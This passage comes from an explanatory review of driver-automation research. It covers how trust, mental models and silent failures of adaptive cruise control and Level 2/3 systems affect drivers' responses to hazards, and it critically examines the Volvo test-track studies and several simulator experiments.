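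The participants drove for 45 minutes on public roads and then moved to a closed track. They texted or watched a video on some runs, and on the seventh run they faced an unexpected event. For half of them, a safety driver in the back seat used hidden controls to steer the car over the edge of the lane. For the rest, the vehicle ahead swerved aside, revealing another that had braked from 40 to 20 mph. Neither the description of the car's ability nor its actual ability had a significant effect on how long the event took to resolve. Thirteen drivers did not react within six seconds, at which point an experimenter intervened.

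Russell and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Gaspar and colleagues, but their statistics were similar. For the effect of training on response time, Gaspar and colleagues obtained a χ² of 3.3 (p = 0.07) and reported that mental models affected response time. Russell and colleagues obtained a χ² of 2.8 (p ≈ 0.09) and reported no effect. Neither result meets the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Russell and colleagues do not say which group was faster, so the two results could point in opposite directions.

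The Virginia experiment also had less chance of finding an effect. The two descriptions differed only in what they said about steering, but half of the drivers met a hazard that called for braking. The car's ACC could brake for that hazard by itself, and the researchers then counted the event as resolved. Several drivers let it brake and said they wanted to "see what the car would do", so the measurement in those cases reflects how ACC brakes rather than how quickly a person reacts.

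Only 48 drivers had a surprise that involved the steering. By then they had spent about 45 minutes learning first-hand how well the car steered, which would have corrected some of what they had been told. Neither description mentioned that the car might suddenly leave its lane on a well-marked road. Gaspar's strong group had learned about the kinds of limits it would meet, but no group in Virginia understood the staged event better than another.

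The descriptions did change how much drivers relied on the car. Those who expected good steering had 3.1 times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel for most of the time, both on public roads and just before the surprise. Russell and colleagues call this three times as likely, but that treats odds as probabilities. If 20 per cent of the cautious group had their hands off the wheel, for example, odds 3.1 times as high would mean 44 per cent of the other group, about twice as many. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.0 to 9.4. On the track, drivers of the car that steered well also looked away from the road for about one more second in every fifteen if they had heard the favourable description.

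Expectations can therefore affect how much drivers rely on the system without measurably affecting how they respond. Most people who take a hand off the wheel can put it back quickly, and 62 of the 96 drivers had their hands on the wheel when the surprise began. A difference in reliance may matter only when drivers have very little time to respond, and an experiment has to give them enough time to stay safe.

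Drivers' reported trust did not explain the difference in reliance. They rated their trust in the steering, rather than in the whole car, and these ratings did not differ significantly between drivers given the two descriptions. After the surprise, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, especially during the video task, but their trust ratings did not change significantly. Either people can change how they use a car without changing how much they trust it, or a seven-point scale is too coarse to detect the change in trust. Russell and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that ratings are less sensitive than measures of hands and eyes.

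### Avoiding the limit altogether

These experiments may underestimate the value of knowledge, because drivers were not free to choose when to use the system. Gaspar's participants were told to drive with ACC on and to set it again after cancelling it. In the Virginia experiment, an experimenter switched on the automated steering. Outside an experiment, a driver who knows that ACC has trouble on sharp bends can switch it off before reaching one, and then doesn't need to react quickly.

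There is some evidence that owners who know ACC's limits are less likely to use it in conditions it handles poorly. Gaspar and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Dickie and Boyle in which drivers who did not know ACC's limits, or were unsure of them, used it on curvy roads more often than drivers who knew them. In the Portuguese road trial, all three cut-ins happened in demanding traffic or on winding roads, where the manual advises against using ACC. The drivers reacted in time, but a better-informed driver might not have had ACC on.

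This works only for limits that drivers can see coming, such as a winding road or heavy traffic, where they can decide in advance to drive manually. They cannot foresee a stopped car on an open motorway, and if they switched ACC off wherever one might appear, they would never use it on a motorway at all. Knowledge of that kind of limit has to help in the few seconds after the car comes into view.

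## Why do some drivers see the hazard and still not act?

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) at Volvo Cars tested whether drivers who have been warned about a car's limits act when they see a hazard. They ran three experiments on a test track near Gothenburg with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving. In two of the experiments, drivers had to intervene to avoid an obstacle. The researchers had told all 76 drivers in those two that the car had limits and that they had to supervise it, but 21 hit the obstacle while looking at it.

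### Thirty minutes behind another car

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. For 30 minutes there was no other traffic, and the Volvo drove almost faultlessly. Then either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag came into view in the lane ahead, about 11 seconds away. The lead car soon hid the object again, and swerved around it when the driver was about three seconds away.

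In the first experiment, the Volvo braked for the dummy car by itself. The 30 drivers had heard only that the car was designed to manage the whole drive and that they should supervise it anyway. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. Only one driver steered before the car braked. This result doesn't show how many would have crashed without the automatic braking, because the car braked two seconds before impact, and many of the drivers who avoided the obstacle in the later experiments steered later than that.

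In the second and third experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle, but drivers got more help. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility. Most of the 60 people in the third attended a half-hour class between a day and two weeks beforehand. The class covered the car's inability to detect objects on the road and included videos of how to respond in risky situations. In both experiments, drivers who looked away for too long got a message on the instrument panel reminding them to watch the road. Half of the people in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

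| Preparation | Obstacle | Hands-on-wheel rule | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Dummy car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Dummy car | Yes | 5 of 15 |

Among the drivers who took the class, nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. The groups were so small that the rule could have lowered the crash rate by up to about 16 percentage points or raised it by up to about 29. The experiment shows that holding the wheel does not guarantee a response, but it does not show that the rule is useless. The rule might help more with other hazards, such as a car that suddenly steers the wrong way.

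The effect of the class is even less certain. Victor and colleagues write that the education did not have the desired effect, but they did not test uninstructed drivers in a car that would not brake, so the class may have prevented many crashes or none.

Some drivers who crashed may have chosen not to intervene. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to, and some drivers mentioned that a collision was probably harmless in a controlled test. But after the class, people hit the dummy car as often as the bag, eight times out of 30 each. The dummy also did not look much like a real car, so the crash rate can't be applied to public roads.

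Drivers in the second experiment had also received another kind of warning when, halfway through the drive, the car slowly drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not help with another, or that the drivers may have regained their trust in the meantime. The second explanation would fit Kraus's simulator experiments, in which trust returned after a single successful overtake.

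### Between seeing and steering

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video of the 76 drivers to time when each first showed surprise, touched the wheel, steered and braked. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, seven had no hand on the wheel at impact, ten never steered and none braked. The other 55 had all started to steer at least a second before they reached the object.

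Drivers can look at an object without noticing it. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed the object until the lead car moved aside, although they had been looking towards it when it first came into view. Victor and colleagues argue that the drivers were paying attention but wrongly predicted what their car would do. They think this explains the results better than inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view. However, the drivers' reports suggest that inattentional blindness could have kept these ten from noticing the object earlier, leaving them three seconds to respond instead of 11.

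Three seconds was still enough time to steer around the object, and the interviews suggest why some drivers did not do so. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this." Another trusted the car because it "had acted error-free during the drive thus far". The car had slowed behind the lead car on bends throughout the drive, but it had never encountered a stationary object. The driver took the car's good record on one task as evidence that it could handle another that looked similar.

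In a separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, Gustavsson and colleagues (2018) found that 20 of the 21 drivers who crashed (95 per cent) had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them that it might not.

### High trust and late steering

After the event, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 of them as high trust, 26 as low trust and four as in between. All 21 participants who crashed were in the high-trust group. If trust and crashing were unrelated, the chance of this would be about two in a million.

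But the other 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Selecting drivers by their high trust ratings would therefore have picked out everyone who crashed, but even more drivers who did not. Something besides trust must have separated the two groups.

Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same time, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before the object, but the high-trust drivers acted later. Among those who did not already have their hands on the wheel, low-trust drivers took hold of it 2.40 seconds before the object and high-trust drivers 1.23 seconds before. The low-trust drivers started to steer at 1.91 seconds and the high-trust drivers at 1.10, which at 70 km/h is about 37 metres and 21 metres from the object.

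High trust went with a long delay in steering for some drivers and almost none for others. The 25 high-trust drivers who avoided the object steered at about the same time as the low-trust drivers. Everyone who crashed was also in the high-trust group, and they steered late or not at all, so the difference of about 0.8 seconds between the groups' steering times partly repeats the difference in crashes. The high-trust drivers who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not, but this difference (p = 0.028) did not meet the threshold of 0.01 that Pipkorn and colleagues had set because they were making several comparisons.

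A more serious problem with the trust ratings is that drivers gave them after the event. A driver who has just hit a dummy car has a reason to say he trusted the automation, since that explains why he did not act. A driver who steered around it may infer from having done so that she did not trust the car. Average trust was about 6 in the first experiment, where the car braked by itself, and 4.5 in the other two, where it did nothing. The outcome may have influenced the ratings, although drivers in the first experiment had also heard less about the car's limits. Pipkorn and colleagues accept the objection and treat trust as associated with late responses, not as their cause.

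The objection also applies to the finding that nearly all the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act, since they reported this afterwards too. Trusting the car to handle a particular obstacle is also almost the same as expecting it to brake or steer, so the trust ratings can't separate the effect of trust from that of the mental model. This overlap may also explain why the ratings were so closely related to crashing, while general trust in ACC had no detectable effect in the 2015 simulator study.

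Behaviour recorded before the event is better evidence, because the crash can't have influenced it. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) analysed 54 of the drivers and linked three patterns during the preceding drive to a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, keeping their gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to the reminders. The first pattern was the most common, occurring in 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed. An algorithm that combined measures of all three identified those drivers very accurately.

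People who later crashed therefore already differed from the others before the obstacle appeared. But these are patterns of attention, and a driver may watch the road less because she trusts the car, is bored or is sleepy. Tivesten and colleagues also developed the algorithm from these drivers' data, so it may be less accurate for new drivers.

### How expectation could delay a response

Predictive processing offers an explanation of how someone can watch an obstacle approach and wait. In Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2018), *Great expectations*, the theory's application to driving starts from looming, the growth of an object's image on the retina as the object gets closer. If θ is the angle that the object takes up in the driver's view and θ̇ is the rate at which this angle grows, then

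τ = θ/θ̇

is approximately the time left before a collision. Looming is often measured as 1/τ, which rises as that time runs out. For a stationary object and a car at constant speed, 1/τ is simply one divided by the number of seconds left. In the Volvo experiments, it was about 0.33 per second when the lead car swerved, 0.52 when the typical low-trust driver steered and 0.91 when the typical high-trust driver did.

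Engström and colleagues propose that drivers brake in response to prediction error, the difference between the looming they see (the apparent growth of the car ahead as the gap closes) and the looming they expect. The usual explanation is that drivers brake when looming itself reaches a certain level. Someone driving manually behind a car at a steady distance expects no looming, so if the car ahead slows down, all the looming is unexpected. Someone who expects the automation to brake also expects the car ahead to grow a little larger before the automation restores the gap. The same amount of looming therefore produces a smaller prediction error, and the driver tolerates more looming before acting.

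When what a driver sees doesn't match what she predicted, she can remove the error by braking or steering, which changes what she sees, or by changing her prediction. In a Level 2 car, she might decide that the car is just braking later than usual. This would describe the driver who crashed after thinking the car might handle the obstacle. But unless researchers measure drivers' expectations in advance, the theory can explain equally well why other drivers acted.

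Safe-D (2021), a US university research programme on transport safety, compared models of drivers' responses using data from real crashes and near-crashes and from a simulator experiment on silent failures. Models based on looming matched the responses better than traditional reaction-time models did. This is good evidence that drivers use looming as a signal, but it doesn't show that their expectations of the automation change how they respond to it.

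### Silent failures of adaptive cruise control

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, tested the role of expectation more directly, using malfunctions instead of a system limit. Forty-nine people followed a van at 100 km/h in a moving simulator. They drove for about 25 minutes with ordinary cruise control, which keeps a set speed but never brakes for the vehicle ahead, and then for about as long with ACC. The van braked six times in each drive. In the second drive, ACC silently failed to respond the third and sixth times.

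Drivers braked much later when ACC failed than when they were using ordinary cruise control. With either system, they braked sooner if the van slowed more sharply. This fits the idea that people respond to looming rather than after a fixed reaction time.

Everyone used ordinary cruise control first, so the researchers can't fully separate the effect of ACC from the effect of drive order. Drivers could have been more tired in the second drive, but they had already seen the van brake six times, which should have made them quicker.

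To explain the delay, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used a model in which evidence for braking accumulates until it reaches a threshold:

dA/dt = k·ε(t) − m + noise.

Here, A is the accumulated evidence, and the driver brakes when it reaches 1. The prediction error ε(t) is the actual value of 1/τ minus the expected one. The gain k determines how strongly the error counts, and m represents all other evidence for or against braking. When the researchers fitted the model to the drives with ordinary cruise control, k was 4.8 and m was 0.025. With these values and no noise, a constant prediction error of 0.10 per second would make a driver brake after 2.2 seconds. If she expected half of that looming, the error would be 0.05 and she would brake after 4.7 seconds. (In a real emergency the error grows, so the times would be shorter.)

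In the first version of the model for ACC, the driver expects the looming that would occur if the system braked normally. The second version keeps the driver's expectations unchanged and assumes that monitoring automation makes people less alert, which reduces the gain k. Both versions predict later braking, so the delay alone is not evidence for one over the other.

The expectation version predicted the average braking times with ACC using the same values that the researchers had fitted to ordinary cruise control. This is impressive because a wrong theory could have matched the size of the delay only by luck. The lower-alertness version needed a new value of k, which fell from 4.8 to 1.6. It also predicted that the extra delay with ACC would shrink clearly as the van braked harder. The delay tended to shrink, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.17).

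However, the lower-alertness version fitted the data better overall. The researchers compared the two versions using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The lower-alertness version scored 260.4 and the expectation version 266.4, a relative likelihood of about 20 to 1 in favour of lower alertness. Braking times varied more with ACC than with cruise control, and the expectation version underestimated this variation.

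This weakness may arise because the expectation version assumes that every driver has a perfect mental model of how ACC brakes. These drivers did not use ACC in their own cars, and more than half of the people recruited had never used it, so their expectations probably differed. A version that let expectations vary between drivers would predict a wider spread of braking times and might fit as well as the lower-alertness version. Both explanations could also be true, since a driver can expect the car to brake and also be less alert.

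Drivers using adaptive cruise control (ACC) braked sooner in the second failure than in the first, but their responses did not get faster in the same way with ordinary cruise control. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues suggest that after one failure, drivers expected that ACC might not work. But a frightening failure could also have made inattentive drivers start paying attention again, so this result doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either.

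When the researchers asked the 49 drivers what had first alerted them to the failure, 27 mentioned that ACC had not handled the situation as they expected, for example that they did not feel the car slow down. Another 12 mentioned the shrinking distance, and nine had not noticed a failure at all. The answers suggest that expecting the car to brake can also help, because a driver who knows when ACC normally brakes may realise soon after that moment that something is wrong. But a driver with three seconds to avoid a stationary car may not have time to wait for that moment.

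### The same obstacle with other systems

If drivers crash because they expect the car to act, they should crash less when it is clear that they must act themselves. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, repeated the Volvo scenario with the dummy car and 48 other employees. Fifteen drove with ACC for 30 minutes and did the steering themselves. The other 33 used a simulated system that took full responsibility for driving, so they could read or use their phones. This system issued a takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before the obstacle, and drivers had to press two buttons to switch it off.

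No one crashed. Drivers who received the early request started braking soonest, some before the lead car had moved aside. Drivers using ACC responded slightly earlier than those who received the late request. So people who had been free to look away from the road for half an hour did better than the people in the earlier experiments who were told to watch it continuously.

Even the result for the 15 ACC drivers is unlikely to be luck. In the earlier experiment, eight of 30 drivers hit the same dummy car. At that rate, the chance that none of 15 would hit it is about 1 per cent. But these were separate experiments, so the drivers or conditions may have differed in other ways.

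The researchers think that once the drivers had taken control, they understood that responding to the obstacle was up to them. But the takeover request was also a warning that something was about to change, and it gave them time to put their hands on the wheel before the obstacle appeared. The results for that group can't separate these effects. The ACC group is more informative because those drivers received no request and still avoided the dummy car.

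But the ACC drivers may also have succeeded because they steered throughout the drive. When people steer, their eyes continually guide their hands. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, this link breaks down when automation steers. The study cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers avoided obstacles less steadily after automatic steering than in manual driving. A driver could therefore know she has to act and still respond poorly because she has not been steering.

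Resting a hand on a wheel that turns by itself is not the same as steering, so this explanation could still hold even though the hands-on-wheel rule did not make people steer sooner. Pipkorn and colleagues suggested in 2021 that drivers may need to apply some force to the wheel to stay involved. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some drivers share the steering while believing that the car will avoid obstacles. If they crashed as often as the drivers in the Volvo experiments, expectation would be the more likely cause.

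### Changing trust before the event

In a 2018 experiment, Körber and colleagues avoided the problem of ratings made afterwards by using the information drivers received before setting off to raise or lower their trust. Each of the 40 participants spent 17 minutes on a simulated motorway in a Level 3 car and met three situations. Taking over was optional in the first and third, but in the second the driver had to take over to avoid a collision.

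In the critical situation, drivers who had received the favourable information took over about 1.2 seconds later on average than the other group. Six drivers who had received it hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. If each group had 20 people and the information made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

This is much stronger evidence of cause than the Volvo ratings, because a collision can't change what a driver read or watched before setting off. It shows that a favourable introduction can lead to later takeovers and more crashes, though trust may not have been the only reason. Information that promotes trust can also change what people believe the car can do, and may suggest that the researchers want them to leave the automation on. No group received neutral information, so it is unclear whether the favourable introduction made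 drivers less safe or the unfavourable one made them safer.

The two studies also differ in where the drivers were looking. In Körber's study, the favourable introduction made drivers look at another task for longer, as their Level 3 car allowed, so some of them may have responded late because they saw the obstacle late. In the Volvo experiments, nearly everyone was looking at the road in the last two seconds, and the drivers who crashed still did too little. Körber's results support the claim that trust affects safety, but much of the effect may have come from drivers looking away from the road. To test whether trust also delays people who are already looking at the hazard, researchers would need to randomly assign drivers different introductions in the Volvo scenario and, before the obstacle appears, ask them what they expect the car to do.

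## Do drivers rely less on the system when the danger is visible?

The drivers in the Volvo experiments spent half an hour on a quiet track before the obstacle appeared, so they had little reason to expect the risk to change. On public roads, danger often comes with warning signs, such as heavy rain, a car cutting in or a wobble in the steering. If drivers rely less on the system when they notice these signs, months of easy driving may do less harm than the test-track crashes suggest.

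Ebinger and colleagues tested whether drivers rely less on the system when the danger is visible, in a simulator experiment published in December 2025. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving each made three 15-minute drives along the same 33 km of motorway in a Level 3 car. They could watch YouTube on a tablet. The researchers told them that they remained responsible for safety, but told them nothing about the system's limits. In the first drive, the weather was sunny and the car drove well. In the second, it rained heavily, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers said that half of each participant's payment would depend on driving performance in that second drive, although they paid everyone in full.

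| Average | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three changes are large and point to lower reliance or lower trust than in the easy drive, though the takeover figures come from only 34 people and the gaze figures from 33. But even in the rain, with a swerving car and money at stake, drivers spent about a quarter of the time looking at the video, which would be dangerous in a Level 2 car.

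Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. Drivers did become more watchful, but none of the slight swerves took the car out of its lane, so we can't tell from the second drive whether drivers had become watchful enough to prevent a crash.

### What made drivers rely less

Rain makes a drive more dangerous without showing that the car has become less capable. Swerving is evidence about the car's ability, so a driver who trusts it less after a swerve may be reacting to poor performance rather than to the stakes. The payment raised the stakes, but it also gave people a reason to take over that was unrelated to trust. Someone who trusted the car completely might still have taken the wheel to show the researchers that they could drive well.

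The swerves alone could account for much of the result. On average, drivers took control two more times in the second drive than in the first. The car swerved four times in the second drive, so taking control at half of the swerves would explain the whole increase. Ebinger and colleagues do not report when the takeovers happened. They also collected every trust rating in the second drive either 10 or 90 seconds after a swerve, when the car's mistake was still fresh in drivers' minds.

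All participants made the low-risk drive first. The researchers argue that this order would, if anything, have hidden the effect, because trust usually rises with use. But they also told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation, to keep the drives distinct. Participants who believed this had good reason to judge the automation anew on each drive, unlike an owner who has used one system for months and then drives into heavy rain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how far such an owner's trust would carry over.

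In *How internal and external risks affect the relationships*, Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues (2021) had 37 drivers use a simulated automated driving system that was either reliable or unreliable, in good or poor visibility. Unreliability reduced trust, but poor visibility did not. Drivers who trusted the system more tended to watch the road less, and poor visibility weakened this link.

A driver may therefore watch the road more closely in fog without trusting the car any less. This fits Lee and See's view that trust is only one of several influences on reliance. So a trust rating from a clear day may be a poor predictor of how closely the same driver will watch the road in fog.

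However, the fog in this experiment was not very threatening. *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes the method of what appears to be the same study. Fog cut the distance at which drivers could see a stopped vehicle from about 1,000 feet to 500, which left them 7 seconds instead of 14. But a spoken warning announced each stopped vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop if the driver did nothing. In the unreliable condition, three of the ten warnings were false alarms. Since fog did not affect the warnings or the emergency stop, drivers could reasonably trust the system as much as in clear weather. On a real road, they would need to know whether fog also affected the car's sensors.

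Trust and use can also change separately on real roads. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla with driving support. The drivers used the support less in unstable traffic and on roundabouts, but driving conditions did not affect how much they trusted it. Perhaps they thought the system was meant for steady traffic, so they didn't trust it less because it was unsuited to roundabouts.

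People can trust automation and still sense danger while using it. Perello March et al. (2023), in *How do drivers perceive risks during automated driving scenarios*, measured blood oxygenation in drivers' brains and asked them how much risk they perceived. Drivers perceived moderate risk as traffic gradually became more complex, and greater risk in a hazardous scenario, although they generally trusted automation and the system was responsible for the driving. The researchers leave the effect of this perceived risk on driving behaviour for future work.

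### After the car makes a mistake

In the third drive of Ebinger's experiment, the weather was no longer bad, but the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Half of the participants experienced these failures early in the drive and half late. Trust fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and by 35 per cent after a late one. The difference was not significant, but with 20 people in each group, the estimate is very uncertain. A late failure could reduce trust by up to about 19 percentage points more than an early one, or up to 12 points less.

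Ebinger and colleagues predicted that an early failure would do more damage than a late one, because drivers who had used the automation for longer would understand the failure better. In discussing the result, however, they say the theory predicts more damage from a late failure, because drivers would have to restructure an established mental model. Both arguments are plausible, so a theory based on mental models could have explained either result. Without a measure of what drivers understand, the theory can't predict which effect will be stronger.

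The researchers propose adding mental models to the feedback loop between trust and reliance. In their account, drivers compare what the car does with what their mental model leads them to expect. A failure creates a sudden mismatch, so trust falls at once. Trust recovers more slowly because drivers first have to work the failure into their model. The proposed loop resembles the cycle that Walker and colleagues describe, but it is meant to explain how quickly each step happens.

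The proposal is reasonable but untested, because the experiment did not measure mental models. Trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, when drivers had seen very little reliable driving since the failure. They might have updated their mental models that quickly, or just been relieved that nothing worse had happened.

Drivers' attention seems to have returned to normal sooner than their trust. They watched the road more when the car failed, then went back to the video about as quickly, while their trust kept rising over several ratings. The researchers averaged gaze over whole minutes, so they can't compare the timing exactly. If this pattern is real, a frightening mistake makes drivers more watchful for only a few minutes, even if they still say they trust the car less.

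*Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?* (Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues, 2022) describes another simulator experiment, in which an early mistake had a longer-lasting effect. Sixty-one people spent 35 minutes in a simulated Level 4 car. On a 350-metre stretch without lane markings, the car zigzagged by up to 1.2 metres. Some drivers met this stretch a minute after setting off and others near the end. Everyone also met roadworks, a slow lorry and a deer, and the car handled all three properly. Drivers who met the zigzag early regained some trust within six minutes, but the later successes did not raise it further. Trust kept growing among drivers who had not yet seen a mistake.

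These results do not necessarily contradict Ebinger's. The early mistake in Manchon's experiment came at the start of people's first drive with the system, whereas Ebinger's participants had already used automation for half an hour. Ebinger and colleagues also measured the immediate drop in trust, while Manchon and colleagues followed trust through the whole drive. For most of that drive, only one group had seen a mistake, so its lower trust does not show that the timing mattered. To test that, the researchers would have to compare the groups the same length of time after each group's zigzag.

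The experiment gives clearer evidence that drivers base their trust mainly on how the car drives. Coloured lights around the cabin were green in normal driving and orange when the system detected a potential problem. For about half of the participants, the lights gave four false alarms and stayed green during two real events. During the false alarms, drivers rated their understanding of the car 16 to 25 points lower out of 100, but their trust did not fall significantly. When the car zigzagged, their trust was 17 to 26 points lower than in normal driving.

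Drivers still paid attention to the lights and looked at the road more when the lights signalled a potential problem. Their gaze also shifted during the lorry and deer events when the lights wrongly stayed green. They may have seen the danger themselves, or looked up because they felt the car slow down. In the debriefings, some drivers assumed a false alarm referred to something they had missed, which may be why false alarms damaged their trust so little.

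### When the car deals with the danger

A dangerous event can also raise trust if the car handles it well. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, He, Stapel and colleagues (2022) had 25 people supervise a simulated Level 2 car at 100 km/h. In one drive, the traffic ahead braked 20 times, in most cases just after another car had merged in front of them. The gap at the start of the merge was as small as 5 metres. The automation was programmed to cope with every event, but in the most critical one, three participants came so close to the car ahead that one thought there had been a collision.

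After each event, participants rated from 0 to 10 how dangerous it had been and how far they trusted the automation. Trust depended mainly on the shortest time to collision during the event (TTC, in seconds):

trust = 8.78 − 6.27 × (1/TTC) + smaller terms.

The models of drivers' braking use 1/TTC, the inverse of time to collision, as their measure of looming. The formula predicts that trust will be 2.5 points lower after an event that came within 2 seconds of a collision than after one that came within 10 seconds. It lowers trust by another 0.75 points if the traffic ahead braked at its hardest rather than its gentlest, and raises it by 0.37 points when drivers meet the same event a second time. The full formula accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in individual ratings.

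Trust varied less than perceived danger. Twelve of the 25 participants gave a trust rating of 7 or more after every event except the most critical, and only seven braked at any point. Average trust in the system rose over the drive from 6.8 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale. Only two participants trusted it less at the end than before, including the one who reported a crash.

These drivers had seen the car cope with danger about 20 times in less than half an hour, so they had good reason to expect it to cope with another merging car. Although they trusted the system more after the drive, they also rated the need to monitor it higher (4.6 compared with 3.0 before), and their willingness to hand over control did not change. But a close call that ends well could do more than an ordinary drive to strengthen a false belief that the car also brakes for stationary vehicles, because the close call looks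 like a harder test.

*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) extended this design with an online questionnaire covering 105 scenarios, including some in which the automated car itself was merging. A questionnaire can cover far more situations than a simulator session, but it records how dangerous people think an event is, not whether they would brake.

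Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) observed drivers in a real car while it avoided an obstacle, in *Do you trust me?*. Thirty-six people aged 30 to 75 first spent about two hours on public roads in a modified Ford. An experimenter in the back seat steered it to simulate Level 2 and Level 3 automation. The participants then followed another car on a test track at about 45 mph in Level 3 mode. As they approached a cardboard box in the lane, either the car in front swerved and theirs braked, or the car in front braked and theirs swerved.

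Of the 34 people with usable video, eleven reached for the controls, but only two intervened, both safely. Twenty-two were looking at the road just before the manoeuvre began, so most were not too distracted to respond. Britten and colleagues conclude that a couple of hours on public roads was enough for most people to trust the system in a sudden event.

The study did not measure trust, though, and participants may have had other reasons for doing nothing. They knew that the experimenter in the back had a second set of controls and could step in. The manoeuvre was also only moderately sharp, at about 0.3 g, and the car was already avoiding the box as it came into view. Leaving the car alone was the right decision, so the low number of interventions is not evidence of overtrust.

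Most drivers did act in the Volvo experiments where the car did nothing about the obstacle. The comparison is only approximate because those drivers were supervising a Level 2 car, but drivers may treat braking or swerving as a sign that the car has detected the hazard. If the car does nothing, they have to decide how long to wait for that sign.

More people may intervene when the event is more alarming. Britten and colleagues cite a 2022 simulator study by Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring in which drivers intervened in 16 to 26 per cent of critical braking manoeuvres, where the gaps were much smaller. Drivers who trusted the automation less were also more likely to take over. In Britten's experiment, two of 34 people (6 per cent) intervened, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent, so the underlying rates in the two studies may not differ.

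Relying less on the system at the last moment is not always safer. Britten and colleagues also describe simulator studies by Roche and colleagues in which drivers had to take control in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. During lane changes, drivers tended to leave their lane or hit the obstacle, and during braking they tended to brake too hard or change lanes unnecessarily. It is much safer for a driver to become wary as the rain starts than to grab the wheel halfway through a swerve, because there is still time to put down the tablet and watch the road.

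### Danger that looks like ordinary traffic

Drivers in Ebinger's high-risk drive could see the rain and the car drifting towards the lane marking, but the driver in San Antonio had neither sign. To recognise the danger early, he would have had to know that his car might not brake for the stopped Honda.

The same difficulty arose in Manchon's simulator, where the car zigzagged on a stretch of motorway with missing lane markings. Drivers could see that the markings had gone, but most participants did not understand why the car had zigzagged and were surprised to learn that such systems need lane markings. Without this knowledge, they had no reason to see an empty stretch of motorway as dangerous before the car went wrong. A driver's mental model therefore affects which situations look dangerous, as well as what the driver does about them.

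Telling drivers that the car will not respond to hazards does not entirely solve the problem. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, published in May 2026, reports a study in which 48 people drove through a simulated town in daylight and after dark, both manually and with hands-off Level 2 automation. The researchers told them that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. In each drive, participants met three hazards that required action and three similar situations that did not, such as a pedestrian who stopped at the kerb.

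Drivers looked at the three real hazards about equally early in both modes, but acted later when the automation was on. The table gives the average time of their first braking or steering, relative to the moment the situation became an actual hazard.

| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-off Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian crosses from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
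| Oncoming car turns across the road | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

People driving manually often responded to a pedestrian who might cross. With the automation on, they tended to wait until the pedestrian stepped into the road, and they were less likely to react to pedestrians who stopped at the kerb. Darkness did not change how soon they acted, although it delayed their first look at pedestrians coming from the left. They also did not act sooner as they met more hazards over the four drives, even though the car never responded to any.

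The researchers suggest that drivers may have expected the car to act despite what they had been told, as in the Volvo experiments. They also point out that drivers needed extra time to put their hands on the wheel. The instruction to keep the automation on as much as possible may have contributed too. A manual driver can easily ease off the accelerator when a pedestrian approaches the kerb, but these drivers had to switch the system off, so it made sense to wait until they were sure. The published results do not include the drivers' trust ratings, which might have helped distinguish these explanations.

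Drivers who are wary of automation can also be slow to respond. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, a January 2026 study of young male drivers, found that they responded to hazards fastest when driving manually. Those who tended to trust other people expected less of the automation beforehand, but reacted more slowly when they shared the driving with it. The study attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else does part of the work. Drivers may make less effort because the car has been doing most of the driving, even if they don't believe it can handle the hazard.

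## What do use and crashes on public roads show?

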